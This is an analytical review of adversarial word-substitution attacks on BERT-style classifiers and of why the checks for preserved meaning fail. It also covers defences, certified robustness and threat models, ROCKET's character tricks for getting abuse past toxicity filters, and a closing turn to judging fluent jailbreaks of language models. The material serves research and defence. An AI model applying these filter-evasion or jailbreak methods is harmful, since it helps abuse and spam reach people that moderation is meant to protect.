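WordNet groups synonyms by sense. "Recommend" can mean to express a good opinion of something, and its only synonym in that sense is "commend". It can also mean to push for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, and its synonyms in that sense are "urge" and "advocate". In a film review that says "I highly recommend it", only "commend" keeps the meaning. PWWS ignores the sense, so it tries all three and picks the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Even "I highly commend it" sounds stiff, so a synonym with the right sense doesn't guarantee a natural sentence.

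To see how often PWWS picks the wrong sense, Chiang and Lee took 4,140 altered news items that had fooled BERT. They used software to guess the sense of each original word from its sentence, then looked up the replacement in WordNet. Of the 26,600 replaced words, 20.2% had a synonym for the right sense, 75.4% had a synonym for some other sense, and about 3.8% had another form of the same word. (In an appendix, they break down the same 26,600 words as 16.2%, 73.2% and 3.9%, with 6.7% in none of these groups.)

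PWWS changed "blood" to "lineage" in an item quoting a scientist who had analysed the blood of the Ukrainian politician Viktor Yushchenko after his poisoning. In another item, it changed "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides", which is gibberish even though each new word is in some sense a synonym for the one it replaced.

The software probably misidentified some word senses, and WordNet's sense distinctions are so fine that some wrong-sense synonyms may still fit. But the 20% figure is plausible, since readers accepted only 13% of PWWS's replacements when Hauser and colleagues showed them the words in context.

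The other sources of candidates contain even fewer dictionary synonyms. For each word that TextFooler had changed in the news items, Chiang and Lee drew up 30 candidates from each of three sources. These are the average numbers of each kind:

| Source of 30 candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
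| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The embeddings therefore offered one right-sense synonym for every four or five words, and BERT with the word hidden offered one for about every twelve. For "private" in the headline text "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", the embeddings suggested "confidential", "soldier" and "camera". BERT suggested "google" and "baltimore" when the word was hidden. When the word was visible, it suggested "independent", which fits well, but also "public". Shorter lists might contain fewer unsuitable words, but they tend to lower the attack success rate, so attackers rarely use them.

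These counts depend on WordNet, which is a strict standard. It lists only a few synonyms for most words, so no list of 30 words could do well. Chiang and Lee treat being a WordNet synonym as the minimum requirement for a replacement. They consider most of the words in the last column unrelated to the original, but they had no readers check this.

Other evidence suggests that the standard is too strict. Only 0.8% of the words that TextFooler swapped into the news items to fool BERT were right-sense synonyms. Wrong-sense synonyms and other forms of the original word bring the total to 9%. Yet readers in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted 24% of TextFooler's replacements in context. So these attacks seldom use dictionary synonyms, but that doesn't mean nearly every replacement changes the meaning.

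### What word similarity can separate

Bad candidates would be harmless if the filters removed them. TextFooler and several other attacks require a minimum cosine similarity between the old and new words in the counter-fitted embeddings. Chiang and Lee tested how well such a threshold separates synonyms with the right sense from each of the other kinds of replacement.

At a given limit, precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that are accepted. A higher limit usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes the filter's performance across all limits in one number. A perfect filter scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 if half the candidate words are right-sense synonyms.

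| Right-sense synonyms against | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter does well on antonyms because Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted these vectors to push antonyms apart, but it does badly on wrong-sense synonyms because each word has one vector for all its senses. The cosine between "recommend" and "urge" is the same in a film review as in travel advice, so no cosine threshold can accept the pair in one and reject it in the other.

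The last row matters most for the stricter attacks. A score below 0.5 means other forms of a word, such as "voted" for "vote", tend to be closer to the original than its true synonyms are. Raising the minimum similarity therefore removes true synonyms first and leaves mostly changes of tense, number or part of speech. These changes roughly preserve the meaning but usually break the grammar.

### What sentence encoders overlook

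Sentence similarity checks are supposed to catch replacements that don't fit their context. Chiang and Lee took the positions where TextFooler had changed a news item and filled one to ten of them with a single kind of replacement. They computed the cosine similarity between USE embeddings of the old and new text in a 15-word window, as TextFooler and BAE do.

Even when random frequent words were the replacements, the average similarity stayed roughly above 0.80. That would pass CLARE's minimum of 0.7 but not the 0.878 in TextFooler's code. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and wrong-sense synonyms scored as high as right-sense ones. Other forms of the same word scored highest. Scores for individual texts overlapped so much that no single threshold could separate good replacements from bad ones.

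When Chiang and Lee compared whole texts instead of windows, the scores were even higher, because a longer text has more unchanged words. They also tried four other encoders. Two, which other researchers had fine-tuned on human similarity ratings, were better at telling antonyms from synonyms. Chiang and Lee describe word-sense results for one of these, and it still could not separate right senses from wrong ones very well. The other two encoders, including the top-ranked one in a popular software package, could not filter out bad replacements either.

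Chiang and Lee explain that most encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share most of their words. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, had already found evidence for this. He tested USE and BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using BERT's context-dependent vectors, on three sets of sentence pairs. The first pairs questions from Quora, and some of the pairs are paraphrases. The second, PAWS, has pairs that share most of their words even when their meanings differ. Morris made the third by replacing 10% to 50% of the words in SNLI hypotheses with either synonyms or antonyms.

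The figures below give the probability that a pair with the same meaning scores higher than a pair with different meanings, so 0.5 is chance:

| Sentence pairs | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| PAWS | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| SNLI with synonyms or antonyms | 0.635 | 0.710 |

USE is good at detecting whether two ordinary questions mean the same thing, but it is not much better than chance when the wording is nearly identical. Word substitution attacks produce only pairs with nearly identical wording. Cer and colleagues found that USE had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, but this is therefore weak evidence of how well it works as a constraint.

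### Wrong verb forms and the grammar checker

TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler, also requires that LanguageTool find no new errors. Chiang and Lee tested this filter on 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool had found no errors. They used a fixed rule to put the verbs into wrong forms, such as "win" for "wins" or "winning" for "won". This changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. It reported none in a sentence containing "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal" and "sets a world record", or in one containing "company miss analysts' expectations".

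One reported error is enough to fail the check, so an item with several wrong verbs may still fail. But TFAdjusted changes few words, so the share of errors the checker catches matters more, and LanguageTool caught about one in five.

TFAdjusted's three filters therefore let through the same kind of mistake. The high limits on word and sentence similarity favour other forms of the original word, and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors. The part-of-speech rule doesn't help much because TextFooler and TFAdjusted allow a verb to replace a noun. To avoid cherry-picking, Chiang and Lee printed the first and last successful TFAdjusted examples in the collection. In the first, a Venezuelan "recall vote" became "recall voted", and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". The last was better, replacing "goods" with "wares" and "tax" with "taxation".

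If many of TFAdjusted's changes were to word endings, that would help explain why readers in the study by Morris and colleagues agreed that TFAdjusted kept the meaning. But some of its few successful attacks break its own grammar rule. These attacks do reveal a weakness in the classifier, which shouldn't assign a news item a different topic because of a wrong verb ending, but a reader would notice the error.

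### Searching for the filter's mistakes

These tests measure how often the filters err on words that the attack did not choose. An attack makes those errors a bigger problem, because it tries many candidates and keeps the ones the filters accept.

Suppose a list of 30 candidates contains one good replacement and 29 bad ones, and a filter accepts 90% of good replacements and rejects 90% of bad ones. On average, 0.9 good and 2.9 bad replacements pass, so about three quarters of those that pass are bad. The attack then keeps only replacements that fool the classifier. Bad ones probably fool it more often, because a change of meaning can change the correct label, and a strange word may be unlike anything the classifier has seen. If they fool it four times as often as good ones, about 93% of the successful replacements are bad.

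Morris and colleagues had blamed weak constraints for the bad examples, while Chiang and Lee considered the candidate lists the more fundamental problem. In this calculation, the effects of the two problems multiply. If 15 of the 30 candidates were good, 31% of the successes would be bad replacements with the same filter.

Every such attack involves two models, the victim and the similarity model, and Morris sorts the results by which of them is wrong. In a first-order adversarial example, the similarity model correctly judges that the meaning is the same, and the victim makes a mistake. In a second-order adversarial example, the similarity model wrongly accepts a changed meaning. An attack that checks only the label and the similarity score can't distinguish the two.

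Morris attacked similarity models directly to show that an attack can fool them. The attack replaces words with their WordNet antonyms and succeeds if it changes at least a set number of words while keeping the similarity above a threshold. It uses GPT-2 to reject antonyms that are much less probable in context than the original word. In one entailment pair, the premise was "Two bearded men sit side by side" and the hypothesis was "Two men are sitting down". The attack changed the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down", which had a USE cosine of 0.93 with the original. The entailment model's prediction correctly changed from entailment to contradiction, but an ordinary attack with a threshold of 0.9 would have counted this as an error by the model.

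Morris then measured how well USE and BERTScore resist such an attack. For each of nine classifiers, he ran an ordinary attack with WordNet synonyms and the antonym attack, which had to change at least three words. He repeated both at a range of thresholds and plotted the synonym attack's success rate against the antonym attack's. A good constraint lets many synonym attacks succeed before it lets through many antonym attacks, so the area under the curve is large. Since neither attack always succeeds, he divided the area by the product of the two highest success rates. If the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 70% and 30%, the score is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. The best possible score is 1, and a constraint that lets through all the antonym attacks at the same threshold scores 0.

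| Texts | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.68–0.73 | 0.57–0.59 |
| SST-2 | 0.42–0.51 | 0.29–0.41 |
| MR | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.45 |

(The ranges cover three classifiers per collection.)

USE scored higher than BERTScore for all nine classifiers, though for one the margin was only 0.001. BERTScore had done better on PAWS and on the SNLI sentences with synonyms or antonyms, so accuracy on fixed pairs didn't predict how well a measure would perform against an adversarial search. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words and USE at judging larger ones.

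He also found first-order examples over twice as often as second-order ones, and concluded that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the victim model. The counts don't support that conclusion, for two reasons. His first-order count assumes that WordNet synonyms keep the meaning, but Chiang and Lee later found that most of the synonyms PWWS used matched the wrong sense of the original word. The antonym attack also needs at least three words with plausible antonyms, which many short sentences don't have, so it can fail even when the similarity model is easy to fool.

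Morris cites human ratings as evidence that two earlier attacks preserved meaning around 65% of the time. That figure seems to be TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 divided by the maximum of 5. But an average rating doesn't measure the share of examples that preserved meaning, and 3.28 is close to "neither agree nor disagree".

Any model used as a constraint, even the best one available, makes mistakes, and an attack that searches against it will tend to find them. Morris points out that the fixed rules for images and audio, such as a maximum change per pixel, avoid this problem because they are simple calculations. Edit distance, used for misspellings, avoids it too. These rules can be calculated exactly, though they can be a poor match for human perception.

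### Language models as judges

A large language model can compare the original and altered texts and judge whether the meaning has changed, in principle taking word sense and context into account. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (2024) uses this method on word substitution attacks and reports that up to 87.9% of the resulting examples were invalid, even when the attacks had to meet a BERTScore threshold. This worst-case figure is consistent with the human studies and with Morris's finding that BERTScore is a weak constraint.

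A language model can probably distinguish "men sitting" from "women standing" much better than cosine similarity can, but it still makes mistakes. If it only grades finished examples, its mistakes affect the estimate about as often as they occur. If an attack uses it during the search and keeps whatever it accepts, the attack will select for its mistakes, as it does with USE. The model's verdicts then can't be used to estimate how many accepted examples are valid, so people would have to check a sample.

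### Similarity scores in attacks from 2025 and 2026

New attacks still use sentence embeddings to measure meaning. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, look for ways to find the most influential words with fewer queries. Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*, use BERT embeddings and gradients to choose which words to change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, train part of BERT by reinforcement learning to propose replacements that damage a particular victim model. The table compares these attacks with two others from 2026:

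| Attack | Source of replacements | Measure of meaning | What the measure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belde and colleagues | WordNet | Cosine from the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 | Describes the results |
| Waghela and colleagues | WordNet or a masked language model | Distance between text embeddings | Forms part of the attack's objective |
| *PivotAttack* | Counter-fitted embeddings | Cosine between sentence embeddings | Picks among the candidates |
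| Singh and colleagues | Counter-fitted embeddings | USE | Describes the results |
| Chen and colleagues | Partly retrained BERT | USE | Rewards the attack in training and describes the results |

Five papers are too few for a survey, but they show that the problems Morris and Chiang and Lee described persist. Belde and colleagues chose their encoder partly for its "robustness to surface-level edits". That robustness is a defect when checking whether meaning is preserved, because a one-word edit can reverse the meaning. Chiang and Lee had also found that this encoder, the top-ranked one, could not filter out bad replacements. On IMDB reviews, one version of the attack fooled DistilBERT 98% of the time with an average similarity of 91%, but that similarity score is weak evidence of how many reviews kept their meaning. The flaw matters less for the paper's main comparison, since all the methods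 for selecting words draw on the same synonyms.

Waghela and colleagues cite Chiang and Lee's paper, but their program still collects WordNet synonyms for every sense of a word. Their objective adds a penalty for changed meaning to the victim model's loss:

L_adv = L_model + λ · ‖E(x) − E(x_adv)‖²

E(x) is the embedding of the text x, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The attack is supposed to raise the model's loss while keeping the distance between the embeddings small. But the printed formula adds the two terms, so maximising the total favours texts that are further from the original meaning. A minus sign would fix this, and the code may well have one. Even then, the penalty would detect a change in meaning only if the embeddings reflected it.

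*PivotAttack* ranks candidate replacements by similarity but sets no minimum score. Even if all the candidates for a word are bad, it picks the one with the highest similarity score from the encoder. Its replacement step limits only the share of words changed.

The reward in *RL-ATTACK* is a weighted average of the damage to the victim model and the USE similarity between the two texts:

r = α · (drop in confidence in the correct label) + (1 − α) · USE(x, x_adv)

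Chen and colleagues then apply USE again to measure how well the trained attack preserves meaning. Training on a score usually raises it, but the attack may have learned either to preserve meaning or to make changes in meaning that USE doesn't detect. A high USE score after training isn't enough to tell which happened.

Singh and colleagues don't use USE during the search, so their scores avoid this problem. Their attack changed far more words than the two attacks they compared it with, but its average USE similarity was only slightly lower. Since even random words lower USE similarity only a little, the attack could have changed the meaning much more than this small difference suggests.

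## Which constraints training, benchmarks and real attacks need

The harm from a faulty meaning check depends on what the adversarial examples are for. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) complain that most papers don't distinguish between exposing security holes, testing how a model copes with unusual input, explaining its decisions and producing extra training data. A harasser may need only a misspelled insult to get past a classifier, but the misspelling doesn't test whether the classifier understands synonyms.

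### Training on altered texts

In the simplest form of adversarial training, researchers attack a classifier on its own training texts, add the successful examples to the training data under their original labels, and train the classifier again. Those labels must therefore still fit the altered texts. If the review in which TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" is added with a positive label, it trains the classifier to treat "baffling" as praise.

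Awkward wording is a smaller problem. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* accepts invalid words and grammatical errors in examples meant only to make a model more robust, as long as the correct answer stays the same. Chen and colleagues are stricter and want small changes and high quality in training data too.

Early results disagreed on whether adversarial training works. In the TextFooler paper, retraining BERT on the attack's successful examples raised its accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on one-sentence film reviews (MR) and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The attack also had to change 21.0% of the words on MR, up from 16.7%.

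Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on MR, training BERT five times on each version of the data. They attacked 9,595 training sentences, which gave them 7,382 examples from TextFooler and 825 from TFAdjusted. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust. Robustness varied a lot between runs, so they suspect that TextFooler's developers trained a single model on each dataset and happened to get a robust one. TextFooler's examples lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Bad labels could explain this difference, but so could the number of examples, since TextFooler produced about nine times as many.

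Hauser and colleagues generated far more examples with TextFooler, 103,026 from news items and 179,335 from short Yelp reviews. Training on them lowered the attack success rate on news from 85.0% to 56.2% but raised it on Yelp from 90.5% to 95.1%. They suspect that the Yelp examples were too weak for the model to learn much from, since 26% of them differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% for news. But examples with so few changes are the most likely to keep their meaning. If the explanation is right, the model trained on news mostly learned to handle TextFooler's odd vocabulary rather than what synonyms mean.

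### Augmentation and voting

Hauser and colleagues then tried a cheaper defence, which doesn't need to run an attack during training. It adds randomly altered texts to each batch of training data:

1. It uses gradients to find the words that matter most to the prediction, up to 40% of the text, and leaves out function words.
2. For each of these words, it collects every word with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings.
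3. It picks one of them at random, with a probability proportional to 1 minus the cosine. Candidates with cosines of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 have chances of 11%, 33% and 56%.
4. It adds the altered texts to the batch under their original labels.

The third step favours the less similar words because attacks do too.

The second part of the defence is a vote, held each time a text comes in. The program makes eight copies of the text and replaces a random 40% of the words in each, again sparing function words. It then adds up the classifier's scores for each label across the eight copies and chooses the label with the highest total.

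| Defence | TextFooler's success, news | TextFooler's success, Yelp | Accuracy on unaltered news | Accuracy on unaltered Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 90.5% | 94.6% | 97.3% |
| Training on TextFooler's examples | 56.2% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Attacking the model throughout training | 34.5% | 59.5% | 92.8% | 95.9% |
| Augmentation | 52.4% | 29.8% | 94.8% | 97.1% |
| Voting | 10.3% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 94.5% |
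| Augmentation and voting | 3.9% | 4.4% | 93.8% | 96.6% |

(The third method took 160 hours on news, against five and a half for augmentation, and Hauser and colleagues stopped it early on Yelp.)

Augmentation probably helps because it adds training examples of rare words. In the news data, the words that TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times in the training set, but their replacements appeared only 18 times. Only 25% of the replacements were relatively more common in the correct class than in any other, compared with 67% of the original words. A classifier that just counted words would have made some of the same mistakes.

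Voting works because successful alterations are rare. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) reports that for about 91% of the sets of allowed alterations it examined, a random alteration had a more than 90% chance of leaving the prediction unchanged. Almost every text had adversarial examples close to it, but they were a very small share of the possible versions. Suppose a review has 10³¹ possible versions and one in a million fools the classifier. An attack can then search for any of 10²⁵ successful versions, but eight versions chosen at random will almost certainly include none of them.

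The results show that most successful attacks depended on one exact choice of words. Hauser and colleagues take the results as further evidence that the attacks succeed by feeding BERT poor data. But a sound substitution can depend just as much on exact wording, so the vote doesn't separate good examples from bad ones.

The 3.9% also comes from a test that favours the defence. TextFooler attacked the classifier without the vote, and Hauser and colleagues then applied the vote to the finished examples. Gilmer and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that a defender who moves second has a large advantage. Several defences that looked good in such tests failed once attackers could respond to them. Hauser and colleagues expect that the full system would still be hard to attack, because random replacements make it difficult to rank words by importance, but they did not test this.

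The defence is also designed for attackers that keep to the same minimum word similarity of 0.5. Hauser and colleagues imposed that limit on PWWS and BERT-Attack before testing the defence against them. The limit alone cut success rates on news from 65% to 16% for PWWS and from 79% to 21% for BERT-Attack. The published versions of both attacks can use words that the defence does not cover.

### Guarantees for every allowed substitution

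A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe, because a better search might have succeeded. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) fixed a set of allowed substitutes for each word and trained classifiers for which they could often guarantee that no combination of substitutes would change the prediction. They couldn't check every combination, because the median film review had 10³¹ of them.

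Their method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range that contains every possible result:

1. For each word, it takes the vectors of the word and its allowed substitutes and notes the smallest and largest value of every entry.
2. It carries these ranges through the network. If one unit computes 2a − b, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, the result must lie between 1 and 4.
3. At the output, it checks the worst case. If the correct label still wins there, the text is certified.

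The ranges also cover combinations of values that belong to no actual word, so the worst case may be worse than anything an attacker could reach. A text without a certificate may still be safe. To tighten the ranges, Jia and colleagues made the worst case part of the training objective:

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper bound on the worst-case loss

Here κ is a weight between 0 and 1, which they raised gradually during training, along with the size of the ranges.

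Robust accuracy, the share of texts that a model gets right under every allowed combination, lies somewhere between the certified figure and the accuracy under an actual attack. These are the two limits for a CNN on IMDB and for a simple model that sums word vectors on SNLI:

| Training | IMDB, certified | IMDB, under genetic attack | SNLI, certified | SNLI, under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
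| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% | 2.3% | 40.5% |
| With random substitutions added | 0.3% | 35.2% | 7.7% | 68.5% |
| With the worst-case bound | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |

With the guarantee, ordinary accuracy fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The guarantee also removed some plainly unreasonable errors. For example, the ordinary CNN classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classified it as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

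Hauser and colleagues say this method doesn't yet scale to large models. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certified BERT with a vote over randomly altered copies of the input text, much like the vote Hauser and colleagues later used. The random copies of an attacked text overlap heavily with those of the original, so if one label wins by a wide enough margin on the original, it must also win on any allowed alteration. SAFER needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any classifier.

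Either kind of certificate depends on the quality of its list of substitutes. Jia and colleagues took their substitutes from the genetic attack's counter-fitted neighbours, but compared them only with the original text, so that meaning couldn't drift through repeated replacement. A word outside the list can still fool a certified model. If a word on the list changes the correct answer, the certificate guarantees that the model gets the altered text wrong. Jia and colleagues relied on the genetic attack's human study for evidence that the substitutes kept the label, but the volunteers in that study had labelled only film reviews. The evidence is weaker for certificates on SNLI, where one noun can decide the answer.

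Jia and colleagues also considered a much simpler defence that treats all neighbouring words as the same word. They found that chains of neighbours can link words with opposite meanings. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 fell into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that couldn't tell these words apart would be perfectly robust to swaps among them but useless for classifying sentiment.

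### Models that ignore changes they should notice

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies excessive invariance, an error in which the correct label changes but the model's answer stays the same. Earlier research had mostly focused on the opposite error, in which a classifier reacts to changes it should ignore. The experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

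Researchers started from an image of one digit, found a similar image of another digit, and made the first more like the second without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit. They also altered some images by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

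One existing model came with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was sound, but it assumed that the correct label never changes within that limit. On the automatic images, the model agreed with the people's labels 63% of the time, and on the handmade ones 12% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 60% for the automatic images.)

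Making a model more robust made it worse at recognizing when a change had turned one digit into another. Among images that people read as a new digit after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary model gave the new label 33% of the time, while a model trained to resist changes of that size never did.

A better measure of similarity would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose a similarity measure always rates two inputs with the same correct label as closer than two with different labels. Anyone could then classify a new input without error by finding the most similar labelled example. The argument applies to text as well as images. A constraint that never let a rewording change a film review's sentiment, and never rejected a harmless rewording in favour of a harmful one, would itself solve sentiment analysis. Attack designers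 therefore can't expect an automatic check to replace human readers, at least on tasks that models haven't mastered.

The same error can occur in text. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) describes attacks that keep most of a text's content but reverse its meaning, and that succeed if the model's answer stays the same. Changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" is an ordinary attack if the classifier changes its answer. But if the new phrase is praise, a classifier that still answers "negative" is wrong.

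Training with loose constraints can produce this kind of blindness. CLIP is a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. In the 2025 paper *Robustness in Both Domains*, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and in Tübingen wanted CLIP's text encoder to give an altered caption nearly the same vector as the original. They chose character edits because word-level attacks often change the meaning even under similarity limits. They cite a word-level attack from 2023 in which 56.5% of the alterations changed the meaning.

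Training the encoder on captions with one altered character raised accuracy in classifying news by topic under one-character attacks from 44.5% to 63.3%. To choose the change to each caption, the program tried a space in 50 random positions, kept the most damaging position, and then tried 50 random characters there.

Changing a single character can still change the meaning, as when "cat" becomes "car". When the program could make any edit during training, CLIP's accuracy in naming the objects in photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Barring edits that create a new English word removed most of that loss and left the encoder about as robust as with unrestricted training. CLIP names an object by comparing the photograph with captions such as "a photo of a cat", so unrestricted training probably made it worse at distinguishing the names of different objects. Misspellings therefore need a meaning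 constraint too, but a dictionary is enough to enforce most of it.

Tramèr and colleagues mention a possible remedy for text. Other researchers had asked people to make the smallest edits that would change a document's correct label. A model trained on the original and edited documents, along with harmless rewordings, would learn which changes affect the label. It can't learn this from TextFooler's examples or random substitutions, because every altered text keeps its old label.

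### Benchmarks

Wrong labels do more harm in a benchmark than in training data, where thousands of correctly labeled examples can outweigh them. If a tenth of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a classifier that labels every text correctly scores 90%, and one that ignores the altered words can score higher.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built *Adversarial GLUE*, or AdvGLUE, to address this problem. They applied 14 attack methods to tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and had people check the results. Around 90% of the candidates either changed the original meaning or misled the human annotators as well, so the researchers discarded them. They kept examples whose labels people had confirmed, in five tasks that cover sentiment, paraphrase and several forms of entailment. The benchmark includes changed words, rewritten sentences and examples written by people. All the models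 they tested still scored far below their accuracy on the ordinary tests, which shows that the attacks exposed some real weaknesses.

A benchmark can discard nine out of ten candidates because it needs only a fixed number of good examples, however many attempts they take. But its scores don't measure how often a model would fail on altered text in general, because every example was selected for being difficult. For new attacks, Hauser and colleagues would likewise rather see a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples and a careful analysis than one of 80% to 90% with nonsensical words.

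Naturalness matters for a benchmark if its scores are meant to predict how a model will handle text from real users. People write "discovered" for "found" and make typos, but few write phrases like "a grates, lanky flick".

### What an attacker has to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues thought that much of the research on defences concerned games that no real attacker plays. They ask researchers to state what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the system, and whether the defender can respond. Researchers should also say what the attacker may submit, which could be:

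- a given input with changes that no person could detect;
- a given input with any changes that keep its content;
- any input that looks genuine to a person;
- any input that carries a certain content, such as malware that still works;
- anything at all.

They also ask for at least one realistic case for each set of rules. In one of their cases, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want to see the match and don't mind the changes. In another, someone posts compromising images of a person to harass them. The person must stay recognisable, but viewers are neither helping the attacker nor looking for signs of tampering.

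They found it harder to identify a case in which an attack has to avoid suspicion. Their candidate is a television advertisement with a hidden command that makes a voice assistant unlock a door. Hiding the command only helps if someone is in the room to hear the advertisement and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud.

In a synonym substitution attack, the attacker has to start from a given text, keep its meaning and avoid suspicion. A spammer who is free to write a new message has a much easier job, so the failure of a synonym substitution attack is only weak evidence that the spammer would fail too.

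Chen and colleagues apply this kind of criticism to text. Someone who wants to post abuse must get it past a filter and make it understandable to people, but has no reason to hide the changes. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries over small changes, grammar and fluency.

One paper compares two ways of disguising a vulgar sentence about a toaster. PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and "place" with "topographic", which made the sentence nonsense. A person would more likely put a space inside the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end. The misspelled insults that got past Perspective in 2017 were of this second kind.

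Chen and colleagues turned such tricks into a program called ROCKET. It first adds harmless words that are common in texts the filter accepts. It then picks words at random and inserts a space or a stray character, deletes or replaces a letter, or swaps two letters, until the filter gives way. They compared it with published attacks on BERT classifiers for toxicity, spam, misinformation, fake reviews and sensitive information. The attacks could see only the classifier's decision and not its confidence. People then rated how well successful examples kept the harmful meaning, with 2 as the maximum:

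| Attack | Success, toxic tweets | Queries, toxic tweets | Meaning kept, toxic texts | Success, computer-written reviews | Meaning kept, fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 | 18.2% | 1.71 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 | 69.0% | 1.27 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 | 94.6% | 0.45 |
| Sememes and swarm | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 | 67.2% | 1.56 |
| DeepWordBug (stronger setting) | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 | 68.8% | 2.00 |
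| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 | 97.2% | 1.78 |

On toxic texts, ROCKET kept the meaning almost perfectly, while the word-substitution attacks destroyed much of it. An insult often depends on one particular word whose synonyms are milder or odd.

ROCKET's texts also had more grammatical errors than the others, but Chen and colleagues found that they had lower perplexity and so scored as more fluent. The researchers suspect that language models are trained on so much informal writing from the internet that misspellings no longer raise perplexity. A perplexity limit could therefore accept ROCKET's output and reject a grammatical sentence with an unusual synonym.

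The argument is weaker for other filters. No attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of the messages in either spam collection, and ROCKET succeeded on only 7.2% and 4.4% of the two sets of unreliable news. The simple tricks that work on abuse filters apparently don't work well on these. Hiding the confidence scores also weakens attacks such as TextFooler, which depend on them. Some real filters hide their scores, but Perspective returned a percentage, so the low success rates for these attacks don't apply to every filter.

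Dyrmishi and colleagues don't consider a text a real threat if it gets past the filter but seems false or machine-made to readers. In their example, an attack altered a fake news item so that it mentioned a "Donald Hobo". The item got past a detector, but hardly any reader would accept it. The attacks in their survey did badly by this standard, since readers suspected 60% of the altered texts.

The two groups agree on validity: abuse has to remain abusive and a false claim has to remain false, whoever reads it. They disagree about naturalness, and each is right about different attackers. Chen and colleagues have the better case on harassment, because the target of a slur misspelled to evade a filter still understands it, knows that somebody meant it, and is no less insulted. Pirates and their customers don't need natural text either. Phishing, fake reviews and fake news depend on the reader's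 trust, which clumsy text can lose. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and Dyrmishi and colleagues write that the right criteria depend on the threat model, so their positions are closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

Neither study directly measured how altered texts affect readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people whether a computer had altered a text, not whether they would believe it or click on a link. They also left out character-level attacks because people notice them and software can reverse them, although these are the tricks that Chen and colleagues attribute to real attackers. Chen and colleagues had people judge whether a fake review kept its meaning, but not whether it would still persuade a shopper. ROCKET got 97.2% of the computer-written reviews past the classifier, but a shopper who sees stray symbols and unrelated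 words in a review may well ignore it.

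## What these findings say about judging fluent jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A fluent jailbreak does this in readable text instead of code or gibberish. Researchers rank jailbreaks by attack success rate, as they do attacks on classifiers, and several faults known from the classifier attacks have recurred.

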